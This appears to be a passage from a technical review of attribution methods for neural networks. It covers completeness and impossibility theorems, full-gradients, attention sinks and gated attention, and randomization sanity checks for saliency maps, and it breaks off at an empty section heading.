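Their theorem concerns a conflict between two requirements. A network built from ReLU units is piecewise linear, meaning that its input space divides into regions, and within each region the output is w·x + b for fixed w and b. The first requirement is weak dependence on the input, which means that the map stays the same throughout each region. This seems reasonable, because a unit change in any given input has the same effect everywhere in the region. The second requirement is completeness, in a looser sense than usual. Some fixed formula must recover the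 output from the map and the input, but the scores need not sum to any particular value.

Suppose a map meets both requirements. Weak dependence means that, within a region, the map can depend only on w and b. These are D + 1 numbers and the map has D, so two different linear functions must share a map. The formula then receives the same map and the same input for both functions and has to return two different outputs, which is impossible. (Strictly, the map must also vary continuously with w and b. Otherwise it could pack two numbers into one by interleaving their digits, but nobody could read the result.)

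Srinivas and Fleuret extend the proof to completeness with a baseline and list the exceptions, which they regard as corner cases. There is no conflict if the network has no biases, or if the input and the baseline lie in the same region, where the bias cancels. A long document and a row of padding tokens would rarely lie in the same region of a large network.

Integrated Gradients satisfies completeness, so it has to give up weak dependence. Srinivas and Fleuret demonstrate the consequence with a function of two inputs:

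- f = x₁ + 3x₂ if both inputs are at most 1
- f = 3x₁ + x₂ if both are above 1
- f = 0 otherwise

The baseline is (0, 0). For the input (4, 4), the first quarter of the path lies in the region where the gradient is (1, 3) and the rest where it is (3, 1). The score of x₁ is therefore 4 × (¼ × 1 + ¾ × 3) = 10, and the score of x₂ is 4 × (¼ × 3 + ¾ × 1) = 6. Other points on the diagonal give different splits:

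| Input | Output | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ | Share of x₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | 6 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 42% |
| (2, 2) | 8 | 4 | 4 | 50% |
| (4, 4) | 16 | 10 | 6 | 62.5% |

All three input points lie in the region where f = 3x₁ + x₂, so a small change in x₁ affects the output three times as much as the same change in x₂. Srinivas and Fleuret find the first two rows counter-intuitive for that reason. But the scores cover the whole path from the baseline, and x₂ contributed more over the first part of it. Leave-one-out gives x₁ and x₂ equal scores in every row, because setting either to zero makes the output zero. Measuring the effect of a small edit, of the whole change from the baseline or of a deletion requires a different score for each.

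Taimeskhanov and Garreau give an even simpler example of the conflict. Let f be 1 when x₁ is at least 0, and 0 otherwise. If the baseline has x₁ = −1 and the input has x₁ = 5, small changes to the input don't change f, which suggests a score of zero. But completeness requires the scores to sum to 1, the difference between f at the input and f at the baseline.

### Giving the bias its own entry

If a map is one number short, an obvious remedy is to add more numbers. Srinivas and Fleuret prove that the output of a ReLU network with biases b_k is exactly

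f(x) = Σᵢ xᵢ ∂f/∂xᵢ + Σ_k b_k ∂f/∂b_k

The full-gradients of a network are its input gradients and bias terms together. These are constant within each linear region, and the formula recovers the output, so full-gradients satisfy both requirements. For the constant function, the inputs get zero and the bias gets 4, which accounts for the whole output.

A large bias part does not prove that the model ignored its input, as one of Srinivas and Fleuret's examples shows. Let f(x) = a − ReLU(b − x) with a = b = 1, and let x be 2. The output is 1 and the gradient is zero, so full-gradients assign the entire output to the bias a. But changing x from 2 to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0, and Integrated Gradients with a baseline of 0 gives x a score of 1, the whole output. The bias part depends on the slope at the actual input, so unlike the base value, it does not show what the model would output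 without that input.

The bias part also contains more than bias parameters. Srinivas and Fleuret count whatever the input gradients leave unexplained as an implicit bias, including the running averages of batch normalization, a common rescaling step in image networks. In the networks they studied, these implicit biases were often much larger than the explicit ones. Curved functions also have implicit biases, even without a constant term. For f(x) = x² at x = 3, gradient times input is 18 and the output is 9, so the implicit bias is −9. A language model without bias parameters could therefore still have a large bias part.

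For display, Srinivas and Fleuret condense the full-gradients of an image network into a single map, FullGrad. They take the absolute values of each component, rescale them to run from 0 to 1, enlarge them to the size of the picture and add them up. This processing means that the entries no longer sum to the output, as they otherwise would apart from biases in layers that have no spatial layout. It also means that a component with tiny values can affect the map as strongly as one with large values. Srinivas and Fleuret acknowledge that FullGrad, being a saliency map, cannot satisfy both requirements. They chose the rescaling because it produced the sharpest maps and did well in tests that remove pixels. In a test where the sign of the scores mattered, keeping the signs worked better.

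Dejl, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Hidden Conflicts in Neural Networks and Their Implications for Explainability*, also score biases separately from inputs. Their method, CAFE, reports a positive and a negative score for each input and for the biases as a group. They point out that the bias scores can reveal predictions driven mainly by biases. An earlier method, Bias Back-propagation, instead attributes the effects of biases to the inputs, which makes such predictions harder to spot.

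### What a score reveals about nearby inputs

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that raw scores that satisfy completeness may be no help in determining whether a small change to one feature would change the output.

Completeness does not determine how steeply a model's output changes near the input, as a model f with one feature shows. Suppose the feature's value is 1, its baseline is 0, and f(1) = 1. Completeness then fixes the score at 1 − f(0), so the score is 1 if the model outputs 0 on the baseline and 0 if it outputs 1. In either case, as the feature goes from 0.9 to 1.1, the output could stay at 1 or climb steeply from 0 to 2, because a straight line can connect either stretch to either baseline value. A score of 0 is therefore compatible with a model that is steep around the input, and a score of 1 with one that is flat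 there.

The general theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's score is what it would get from its own function alone. Integrated Gradients and SHAP have both properties. The theorem also needs two conditions:

- The feature can vary continuously around its present value, and the baseline lies at least partly outside the range of changes that the analyst cares about.
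- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any local behaviour in question with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size qualify. Linear models do not, and for them the scores are informative.

The analyst uses the scores to decide whether the model is sensitive to the feature. Let p be the probability of recognizing a sensitive model and q the probability of recognizing an insensitive one, each in the worst case over the class. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that p + q ≤ 1. Tossing a coin without looking at the scores achieves p + q = 1. The same limit applies to deciding whether raising a feature would increase or decrease the output, which matters to someone trying to get a loan approved.

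A worst case may not be typical, since training might not produce the models that cause it. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also studied the average case. They prove that for simple curves of the form axⁿ − x, with the coefficient a drawn at random, the sign of a complete and linear score disagrees with the sign of the slope at the input between a quarter and half of the time.

Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tabular data (such as credit approvals and wine origins) and three of small images. They varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and tested whether the attribution scores predicted the effect on the network's output. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to guessing in almost all the experiments. Plain gradients and two other local methods sometimes did much better on the tabular data, though not reliably,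 and no method did well on the images. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that networks trained on tabular data are simpler, so the gradient at one point says more about how the network behaves nearby.

The alternative they propose is to run the model on changed inputs and look. They analyse this for models whose output cannot change faster than L per unit of input. Suppose the analyst wants to detect an effect of at least ε when a feature moves by up to δ. The test tries n random changes and reports a dependence if any of them moves the output by more than ε. It never raises a false alarm, and it detects a real dependence with a probability of at least

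1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, each run has a 0.4 probability of detecting the effect, so five runs detect it 92% of the time. The number of runs needed rises exponentially with the number of features that must change together. For ten features, such as the pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues need about 20,000 runs to exceed 90%. The advantage of direct evaluation is that it measures the behaviour in question, whereas a complete score mixes that behaviour with what the model does at a distant baseline.

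Despite the theorem, completeness can still help check whether a language model used a document. This check compares two inputs, the prompt with the document and the prompt without it. If the prompt without the document is the baseline, the raw scores sum to exactly the difference between the two outputs. An analyst can get the right answer by adding them up, but running the model twice gives the same answer with less computation. The theorem applies when the analyst uses a particular score to infer the effect of rewording a passage or changing a number in it.

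### When retraining changes the ranking

A different problem arises when features are collinear, meaning strongly correlated, such as income and debt-to-income ratio in lending data. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that no ranking of such features can be at once faithful to each trained model, stable when someone retrains the model, and complete. "Complete" here means that the ranking orders every pair of features, and has nothing to do with the sum of the scores.

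The proof is short. If two features are interchangeable, one training run may rely more on the first and another run more on the second. A faithful ranking must match each model, so it changes between runs. A stable ranking that puts either feature ahead is wrong for one of the models. The only way to avoid this is to report a tie, as Caraker and colleagues recommend. They average the SHAP importances of about 25 separately trained models and report no order where the difference is too small to trust. In their survey of 77 public datasets, 68% had rankings that changed with retraining. They checked the core proof in Lean, a language for computer-verified mathematics.

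This result adds a limit that would remain even if every score were exactly right for its model. An auditor who finds that income was the main factor in a credit model may be correct about that model and wrong about the next one trained on the same data. (Caraker and colleagues also describe Bilodeau and colleagues as proving that completeness and linearity cannot coexist. They can, as Integrated Gradients shows. What Bilodeau and colleagues proved is that having both gives no guarantee about local behaviour.)

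### Should completeness be required?

Completeness is useful because it lets an analyst check the attribution scores against the total effect. If the scores don't add up to that effect, there is a bug or the method used too few integration steps. If they sum to nearly zero but the output is large, the model produced most of that output on the baseline too. Dejl and colleagues required CAFE to satisfy completeness, even though they designed the method to show effects that other methods miss.

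In *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*, Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018) reply to researchers who had used completeness to argue against measures like theirs. They find the demand for completeness "difficult to get behind", and they separate attribution, the amount of an output that belongs to an input, from influence, the sensitivity of the output to that input. Their own measure, the average gradient over a chosen set of inputs, measures influence. In a model that prices a flat at 2 per room, the influence of the number of rooms is always 2. Its attribution is 2 times the difference between the flat's number of rooms and the baseline number, so a flat with the baseline number gets an attribution of zero. That zero is accurate, but it does not mean that the model ignores the number of rooms.

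Leino and colleagues also point out that some game-theoretic indices of voting power satisfy completeness and others do not. Which index is appropriate depends on how independently the voters behave. Suppose three people decide by majority. If the others vote at random, each person's vote is decisive half the time, so each has a power of 1/2 and the powers sum to 1.5. The Shapley value instead measures each person's share of the decision, which is 1/3. Rescaling the powers to sum to one also gives thirds, but the rescaled values no longer show how often each vote is decisive. Leino and colleagues expect both attribution and influence to be useful.

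Taimeskhanov and Garreau object that the usual axioms are too restrictive. They prove that for smooth models, any method satisfying completeness, sensitivity and linearity gives attributions equal to the gradient at any chosen point times the difference between the input and the baseline, plus a remainder. If the method also responds to small changes in the model in a controlled way, the remainder is bounded by a quantity that grows with the number of inputs and the curvature of the model. They worry that every such method could inherit the known faults of gradient times input, such as a tendency to highlight edges in images regardless of what the model learned.

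The worry is strongest for nearly linear models. A large network can have thousands of inputs and sharp curvature, which may make the limit on the remainder too loose to rule out much. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values both satisfy all three axioms but give different attributions for a function that returns the smaller of its two inputs. This suggests that the axioms leave much of the attribution undetermined.

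Taimeskhanov and Garreau propose an alternative that keeps linearity and drops the other two axioms. They choose scores for functions that are 1 inside a box and 0 outside it, then build other functions from these. In one version for two inputs between 0 and 1, the score of x₁ is the average output over all values of x₂, with x₁ held at its actual value. For the constant function f(x) = 4, each input gets a score of 4. These scores are valid averages, but a reader would have to subtract the model's overall average to see that neither input matters. Giving up completeness removes a restriction, but in this case it also removes the built-in comparison with a model that lacks the information.

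The critics have a stronger case about how the total is divided among the inputs. Dejl and colleagues describe a neuron that computes ReLU(0.9x₁ − x₂), where x₁ stands for chest pain and x₂ for pain that worsens with breathing, which makes a heart attack less likely. The output is 0 with both symptoms or with neither, so their total effect is zero. Integrated Gradients gives both symptoms a score of 0. Shapley values give them 0.45 and −0.45. CAFE, at its most conflict-sensitive setting, also gives them opposite scores that cancel. All three satisfy completeness, but only Shapley values and CAFE show that the second symptom suppressed the effect of the first. Such conflicts seem to be common. In the fully connected networks they examined, an average of 49% of neurons had conflicts that gradient-based methods missed.

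Completeness is therefore a useful check on the sum of the scores if the analyst keeps the raw scores and the base value. It fixes the total that the method divides among the inputs, but it doesn't determine each input's share except in simple cases, such as a model that uses only one input. Once someone divides the scores by their sum, completeness no longer constrains them, because any scores with a nonzero sum will total 100% after that division.

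## Attention weights, which must sum to one

Attention weights differ from most attribution scores because the model itself normalizes them, before any analyst sees them. A transformer has many layers, and each layer has many attention heads working in parallel. Every token has a vector, and each head adds something to it. At one token's position, a head does this in four steps:

1. It multiplies the current token's vector by a learned matrix to get a query, q. Two other matrices turn the vector of each visible token j into a key, kⱼ, and a value, vⱼ.
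2. It scores how well each key matches the query: sⱼ = q·kⱼ/√d, where d is the number of coordinates in a key.
3. Softmax turns the scores into positive weights, αⱼ, that sum to one.
4. It adds up the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight: o = Σⱼ αⱼvⱼ. A last matrix converts o into the vector that the model adds at this position.

Softmax depends only on the differences between scores. If four tokens all score −8 because none of them matches the query, each still gets a weight of 0.25. Bae, Park and colleagues (2026) point out in *Affine-Scaled Attention* that the model therefore cannot lower all the weights at once, even when no token is very relevant. With ordinary value vectors, the head would then output an average of four irrelevant tokens.

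Trained models usually get around this by giving nearly all of a head's weight to an attention sink, a token whose value vector is close to zero. The sink is usually the first token because, in most language models, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the first is the only one that every token can attend to. In *From Attention to Activation*, Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) tested this explanation by letting the first ten tokens in a small GPT-2 model attend to one another. A sink still formed, but on the fifth token.

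### A dormant head that looks attentive

Take two heads that each see five tokens. The first token's value vector has length 0.01 and the others have length 1.

| | Dormant head | Active head |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the first token | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Weights on the other four | 0.030, 0.010, 0.005, 0.005 | 0.570, 0.190, 0.095, 0.095 |
| Greatest possible length of the output | 0.06 | 0.95 |
| Weights renormalized over the other four | 60%, 20%, 10%, 10% | 60%, 20%, 10%, 10% |

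An analyst can reasonably leave the first token out of a heat map because it makes the other tokens look pale. Renormalizing the remaining weights, however, makes the two heads' maps identical, even though the four remaining tokens contribute 19 times as much to the active head's output as to the other head's.

Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, give a formula that shows what the renormalization removes. If the sink's value vector is negligible, the output is

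o ≈ (1 − α_sink) × Σ_{j≠sink} α̃ⱼvⱼ

where α̃ⱼ = αⱼ/(1 − α_sink) is the renormalized weight of token j. The factor 1 − α_sink works like a volume control for the whole head. It is 0.05 for the dormant head and 0.95 for the active one, and a map of the α̃ⱼ leaves it out. An analyst who prints it beside the map can recover the original weights.

Weights like the dormant head's are common. Kaul and colleagues found that the first token received 52% of all attention in GPT2-Medium, averaged over heads and layers. In Llama models, the first token received the largest weight up to 98% of the time. Fu and colleagues found that the first token's value vector was consistently close to zero in length in several models with ordinary attention. Setting it to exactly zero barely affected performance. They also cite earlier work in which researchers switched off more than a quarter of a model's heads without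 losing accuracy.

The small amount that a sink adds may not depend on the prompt. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 papers, describes evidence that a sink's contribution is nearly the same at every position and for every input. If so, it works like a bias, a constant that LRP has to assign to something.

### Why softmax models form sinks

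*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that a model needs a sink to solve at least one task, so a better optimizer could not avoid it there. In this task, the model reads a sequence that begins with a special token and contains one trigger token at a random position. At the trigger, the model must output the average of all the tokens so far, excluding the special one, and at every other position it must output zero.

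For a model with one attention layer, the theorem covers every position except the trigger. As the model's worst error approaches zero, the weight on the first token must approach 1 at all of these positions, with probability as close to 1 as desired. The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a head solves the task almost perfectly but keeps some fixed amount of weight on ordinary tokens where it should output zero. To keep the output near zero, its value matrix must shrink those tokens to almost nothing. But at the trigger the head must output the average of such tokens, and it can't because the matrix has erased the differences between them. Only the first token can receive the weight without causing this problem, because it has no content that the head needs to output.

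The argument applies to any rule that keeps the sum of the weights above some fixed positive number, even if the sum isn't exactly one, as long as adding a token to the sequence never raises another token's weight.

ReLU attention has no such minimum. It sets negative scores to zero and divides by the number of tokens so far, so the weights need not sum to a fixed total. Ran-Milo constructs a one-layer ReLU model that solves the task perfectly with no weight on the first token. Its weights are all zero where the output should be zero, and equal and positive at the trigger. Among models trained on sequences of 16 tokens, a softmax model put nearly all its weight on the first token at every ordinary position, while a ReLU model put almost none there and solved the task about as well.

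The guarantee is much weaker for deeper softmax models. At least one layer must form a sink at one or more ordinary positions, but the theorem does not specify which layer or position. It covers single-head attention layers stacked directly on one another, a simpler design than a real transformer. Ran-Milo also trained models with several heads and with residual connections, which carry each token's vector past a layer. In one of these models, which had four layers of four heads each, most of the evidence again indicated sinks, but one head in the last layer gave the first token almost no weight.

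The task is artificial, and nobody has shown that a language model must solve it, but it resembles the behavior researchers have found in some real heads. Ran-Milo cites one in Google's Gemma 7B that becomes active at apostrophes and otherwise attends to the first token. Another, in Meta's Llama 2-7B, spreads its weight across tokens when the input is computer code but concentrates it on the first token when the input is Wikipedia text.

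A lemma from June 2026 concerns the sink's value vector. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, consider a head that gives a token s a weight of at least 1 − ε and produces an output no longer than δ. If V is the length of the longest value vector, then

‖v_s‖ ≤ (δ + εV)/(1 − ε)

where ‖v_s‖ is the length of the sink's value vector. The reason is that the other tokens share a weight of at most ε, so together they can cancel at most εV of the sink's contribution. With a weight of 0.95 on the sink, V = 1 and an output no longer than 0.01, the sink's value vector can be at most 0.063 long. If the weight is exactly 1 and the output exactly zero, the value vector must be zero too.

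The lemma assumes a sink and does not prove that a silent head needs one. A head could also be silent by spreading its weight over value vectors that cancel. Fesser and colleagues trained a single head to output zero for some tokens and copy others, and in every run it learned a sink instead of canceling value vectors. The lemma also covers only one head. In a full model, large outputs from two heads could cancel each other.

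### Sinks that carry content

A token can also attract most of a head's weight because the head is copying information from it to other tokens. Fesser and colleagues call this a broadcast. The token's value vector has an ordinary length, and every token that attends to it receives nearly the same addition. They produced this behaviour by training a two-layer transformer to add a rotated copy of one chosen token to every position. The first layer learned to attend mainly to that token, whose value vector was about as long as the others (roughly 5.5). A broadcasting head and a dormant head both appear as a vertical stripe on an attention map.

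The length of the value vector distinguishes two kinds of attention sink. In DINOv2-G, a large vision transformer, Fesser and colleagues found one group of sinks, mostly in the early and middle layers, with value vectors less than a fifth of the usual length. Another group, in the deeper layers, had value vectors of ordinary length. When the researchers set the value vectors to zero, the model's final representation of the image changed little for the first group but clearly for the second. Giving a sink from the first group an ordinary value vector disrupted the representation.

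This evidence comes from image models, where every position can attend to every other. Something similar may happen in language models, since Fu and colleagues point to earlier work in which punctuation marks attracted large weights and often collected information from the words before them. If a document ends a sentence with "the capital has moved to Lyon", a later token could pick up that fact from the full stop. An analyst who removed punctuation from the attention map as meaningless would then also remove the route from the document to the answer.

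### Changing the normalization

If the fixed total causes dormant heads to form sinks, giving a head another way to switch off should make them disappear. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, tried this by multiplying the head's output by a gate, a learned number between 0 and 1 computed from the current token. They trained models with 15 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens and compared several kinds of gate. Kaul and colleagues instead changed the softmax, in a GPT-2 model with 130 million parameters:

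αⱼ = exp(sⱼ)/(1 + Σ_k exp(s_k))

The added one acts like an extra token with a score of zero and no value vector. If all the real tokens have very low scores, their weights can now all be close to zero.

| Attention | First token's share of attention | Sum of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax (Qiu and colleagues) | 46.7% | 1 |
| Gate for each coordinate of each head's output | 4.8% | 1 |
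| One gate for each head's output | 7.3% | 1 |
| Same gates for all heads | 30.1% | 1 |
| Gates on the value vectors | 29.7% | 1 |
| Gates that ignore the input | 36.4% | 1 |
| Gates that cannot go below 0.5 | 45.1% | 1 |
| Ordinary softmax (Kaul and colleagues) | 46% | 1 |
| Softmax with an added one | 4% | Less than 1 |

The gate in the table that cannot go below 0.5 can never switch a head off, and it left the sink almost intact. Gates that ignore the input, or that all heads share, cannot switch off one head for one token, and they removed only part of the sink. The best gates also improved the model's predictions, so a worse model does not explain why the sinks disappeared. In Kaul and colleagues' experiment, performance did not change.

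Su and colleagues quote a larger reduction for softmax with an added one, from 65% to 3.3%, which is also in the abstract of Kaul and colleagues' paper. These figures measure how often the first token gets more weight than any other, not its share of the attention. They come from a 1.4-billion-parameter model that Kaul and colleagues also trained with a new optimizer. In the smaller model, where only the softmax changed, the same measure fell from 53% to 2%.

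Two other methods drop the requirement that weights sum to one. Softpick replaces softmax with a rectified function, and Su and colleagues report that 0% of its attention counted as sinks in models with 340 million parameters. Sigmoid attention computes each weight from its own score alone, and according to the survey it produces no sinks either. Together with the ReLU attention results, these findings strongly suggest that normalization is the main cause of dormant sinks, but they do not show that it causes broadcasts. In Fesser and colleagues' vision models, gating removed the sinks with near-zero values but increased the number that behaved like broadcasts.

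Developers have adopted some of these changes. Fu and colleagues list Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6 as using gated attention. OpenAI's GPT-OSS and DeepSeek-V4 replace the 1 added to the softmax denominator with exp(b), where each head learns its own b. Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen3 use ordinary softmax.

Gating leaves the attention weights summing to one, as Bae and colleagues note. A head with a gate of 0.01 can spread its weights over a document as 60%, 20%, 10% and 10%, with no sink to show that it is dormant. This could easily happen, because the average gate in Qiu and colleagues' best model was only 0.116. An attention map for such a model is therefore more misleading than one for an ordinary transformer unless it includes the gate values.

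With an added term in the denominator, a dormant head's weights have a small sum, so the raw map shows that the head is dormant. Dividing the weights by their sum hides this. Fu and colleagues note that in DeepSeek-V4 the first token can still receive substantial attention even with the added term, so the analyst also has to subtract that token's weight.

### Attention as an explanation

Researchers were already arguing about attention maps in 2019. Jain and Wallace found that attention weights correlated poorly with other measures of importance, such as gradients, and that the weights could often be changed without changing the output much (recounted in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025). Serrano and Smith found that a weight helped predict the effect of setting it to zero, but that gradients predicted that effect better. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied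 to Jain and Wallace that whether attention explains a model's output depends on what counts as an explanation.

Very different weights can give the same output, because moving weight between two tokens with the same value vector changes nothing. A natural correction is to multiply each weight by the length of its value vector. For the dormant head above, this gives 0.0095 for the first token and 0.030, 0.010, 0.005 and 0.005 for the others. For the active head, it gives 0.0005 for the first token and 0.570, 0.190, 0.095 and 0.095 for the others. The products no longer exaggerate the sink, and their sums, 0.06 and 0.95, distinguish the two heads. Dividing each head's products by their maximum would hide most of that difference. The products also ignore the direction of the value vectors, so two tokens with equal weights and opposite value vectors both get high scores even though their contributions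 cancel.

Even a perfect account of a head's output would not show that the answer depended on the prompt. A head may copy "Paris" from a document in the prompt, with a large attention weight and a long value vector, even when the model would have answered "Paris" without the document.

A large share on the first token is equally weak evidence that the model ignored its prompt. The few heads that are active may have read everything that mattered. Averaging 1 − α_sink over all heads does not solve this, because the average may say more about the model than about the prompt. In models with 2 billion parameters, Fu and colleagues found that the same small group of heads was active on different datasets. (The Llama 2-7B head that responds to code is an exception to this pattern.)

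Cohen-Wang and colleagues try to find out from experiments which heads matter. Their method, AT2, gives part i of the prompt the score

φᵢ = Σ_{ℓ,h} θ_{ℓh} × A_{ℓh}(i)

where A_{ℓh}(i) is the total weight that head h in layer ℓ gives to that part, averaged over the tokens of the answer. The coefficient θ_{ℓh} sets how much this head counts. To learn the coefficients, AT2 hides random halves of the context and measures how the probability of the original answer changes. It then adjusts the coefficients until the summed scores of the visible parts predict those changes. Training on 2,000 examples with 32 ablations each takes about 64,000 runs of the model. After that, scoring a new answer takes less than half the time of a single run.

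In one example, Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini answers a question about the shortest field goal in an American football match. The plain average over heads gives its highest score to a seemingly arbitrary token, while AT2, which uses the learned coefficients, highlights words related to the answer. Over several datasets, AT2 predicted the effects of ablation about as well as methods that run many new ablations for every answer. This held for Phi-3.5-mini, where the plain average did badly, for Llama 3.1 8B, and when Cohen-Wang and colleagues attributed the final answers of a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B, to its intermediate reasoning. Coefficients learned from general instructions worked about as well as those learned from the task itself. Attention weights therefore do contain usable information about which parts of a prompt matter, once ablations have shown which heads are informative.

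But AT2 does not learn how much those parts matter. Its training maximizes the Pearson correlation between the predicted and measured effects, with the measured probabilities converted to log-odds. Since correlation ignores scale, a document whose removal shifts the log-odds by 0.02 can count as much in training as one whose removal shifts them by 5. AT2 does not renormalize the attention weights, so its raw scores may still be small when the heads it weights most heavily attend mostly to the first token. But the training does not tie the size of the scores to the size of the effect.

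One of the two tests that Cohen-Wang and colleagues use also ignores the size of the effects, because it compares only the ranking of the predicted and measured effects. The other test measures size by removing the five highest-scoring parts, running the model again, and recording how far the log-probability of the answer falls, so its result doesn't come from the attention scores. In their displays, they divide the scores by the highest one in each example, which hides even the size of the raw scores.

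## Experiments in which the right answer is known beforehand

Researchers who study a deployed model rarely know which parts of the input it used, so they cannot check whether its attribution scores are correct. They can avoid this problem by fixing the answer in advance. To do so, they randomize a network's learned weights, plant a clue that the network has to use, set its weights by hand, or train it on data with nothing to learn.

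### Maps of randomized networks

Replacing a network's weights with random numbers destroys everything the network learned. If the saliency map looks the same before and after, the map cannot show what the network learned.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, ran this test on Inception v3, a large image classifier, and on two small networks trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They randomized the layers one after another, starting at the output, and recomputed the maps at each step. They compared maps by taking the absolute value of every score and calculating the Spearman correlation, which depends only on how these values are ranked. On 200 images from each dataset, they found that random and trained networks gave similar maps, both visually and by this measure. They suspected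 that a network's architecture picks out edges and other simple features even before training.

Sundararajan and Taly (2018), two of the inventors of Integrated Gradients, replied in *A Note About*. They examined only their own method and only on MNIST, and traced the similarity to two choices in the comparison.

One was to count the black pixels. The baseline was a black picture, and Integrated Gradients gives a score of zero to any pixel that is the same in the input and the baseline. Nearly 80% of a typical MNIST image is black, so any two networks agree exactly on most of the map. If a fraction p of the pixels is zero in both maps, and the other scores are positive and unrelated, the Spearman correlation is about

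3p / (3p + (1 − p)²)

This is 0.86 when half the pixels are shared zeros and 0.98 when 80% are.

The other choice was to take absolute values, which puts all those zeros at the bottom of both rankings. With the signs kept, the zeros fall in the middle and no longer create a correlation. Sundararajan and Taly repeated the test on 50 random MNIST images:

| Comparison of the trained and randomized networks | Spearman correlation |
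|---|---|
| Absolute scores, all pixels | Close to 1 |
| Absolute scores, only pixels that are not black | About 0.4 |
| Signed scores, all pixels | 0 |

The 0.4 in the middle row is a floor set by the formula, which multiplies each averaged gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline, here its brightness. Even when the gradients are random, two maps still correlate because both are multiplied by the same brightness. Sundararajan and Taly measured the average correlation between such maps at 0.424 (99% confidence interval 0.413 to 0.437).

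Sundararajan and Taly also redrew the maps with positive and negative scores in separate colours, and parts of a figure 8 visibly flipped sign as they randomized the layers. These maps still didn't show how large the scores were, because min-max scaling "destroys the magnitude information". They therefore printed the sum of the raw scores under each picture. By completeness, this sum approximates the difference between the network's logit for the picture of the digit and its logit for the black picture. The sum fell towards zero as they randomized more layers, while the map continued to show strokes of the digit.

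The size of that fall probably depends on how they randomized the weights. The new weights had a standard deviation of only 0.01, which tends to produce outputs near zero. Larger random weights might have given a large but meaningless sum, so a sum near zero isn't a general sign of an untrained network.

Sundararajan and Taly conceded that they had not shown attribution methods to be trustworthy, only that this experiment did not show them to be untrustworthy. They also agreed that people look at the pictures and not the numbers, and that the pictures needed more work. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, a longer paper from the same year, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) in turn reported the correlations with and without absolute values, and confirmed that the signed correlation drops to zero almost as soon as the top layers are randomized.

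They kept the warning about pictures. On ImageNet photographs, two measures of image similarity stayed high for Integrated Gradients even without absolute values, and the outline of a bird was still visible after they randomized many layers. They acknowledged in a footnote that scaling every map to the range from −1 to 1 hides the sum of the scores, but argued that this would not affect how people perceive the maps. That is probably true, which is a good reason to print the sum as a number.

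The longer paper also compared the methods. Plain gradients passed, as did GradCAM, which makes a coarse map from the last convolutional layer. Guided Backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients during backpropagation, gave practically the same map however many layers were random. Integrated Gradients and gradient times input fell in between, because the signs in their maps changed but the visible shapes did not. The same happened when Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels until they had memorized more than 95% of them. These networks were no better than chance on new images, yet their Integrated Gradients maps still looked like digits.

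Multiplying by the input explains much of this. If the input is a bright digit on a black background, multiplying it by any set of numbers gives a speckled digit. Adebayo and colleagues point out that an edge detector, which involves no model, produces pictures similar to some saliency maps. A convincing shape on a normalized map may therefore come from the image alone. However, a randomized network still reacts to its input, so the test shows whether a map reflects what the network learned, not whether the output depended on the input.

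### Using the test to rank methods

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) object to using the randomization test to choose between methods in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. Several of them helped invent LRP, which scores poorly on the test. They blurred the regions that each map rated highest in 1,000 ImageNet images and measured how far the network's output fell. Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP did much better than plain gradients, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, which is roughly the reverse of their ranking on the randomization test.

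Noise is one cause of the mismatch. SSIM, a common measure of the similarity between two maps, depends on their covariance. Maps of pure noise have no covariance with each other, so they appear to change as much as possible when the weights change. Binder and colleagues prove that uncorrelated noise gets close to the best possible score on the test, although it explains nothing. The gradients of deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which helps them pass the test.

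Randomizing the top layers also leaves much of the network as it was. If the untouched lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, the random layers above them can't either, so a correct map leaves the grass pale before and after randomization. Strong signals also tend to stay strong. Suppose two equally large groups of neurons feed a neuron with random weights, and every activation in one group is at least ten times as large as any in the other. A theorem by Binder and colleagues implies that the weaker group has at most about a 3% chance of making the larger positive contribution. They also randomized single layers of a ResNet-34, whose skip connections carry signals past each layer, and found that the 1,000 class logits stayed correlated with their old values, so a faithful map of that network should hardly change.

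Binder and colleagues still accept that changing a model's parameters should change its explanation. They recommend the test as a yes-or-no check and advise against ranking the methods that pass it. They also concede that blurring is an imperfect standard, since different ways of altering an image give different results.

Researchers continue to use the test in several forms. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer*, a 2025 paper, uses the rank correlation. *REPEAT* (2024) and *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) use a cheaper version that compares the complexity ξ of the maps from a trained and a fully random network:

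(ξ_random − ξ_trained) / ξ_trained

A positive result means the trained network's map is more concentrated. *REPEAT* describes complexity in terms of entropy, which measures how evenly a total is spread. Like a correlation, entropy does not depend on how large the total is.

### Clues that a network has to use

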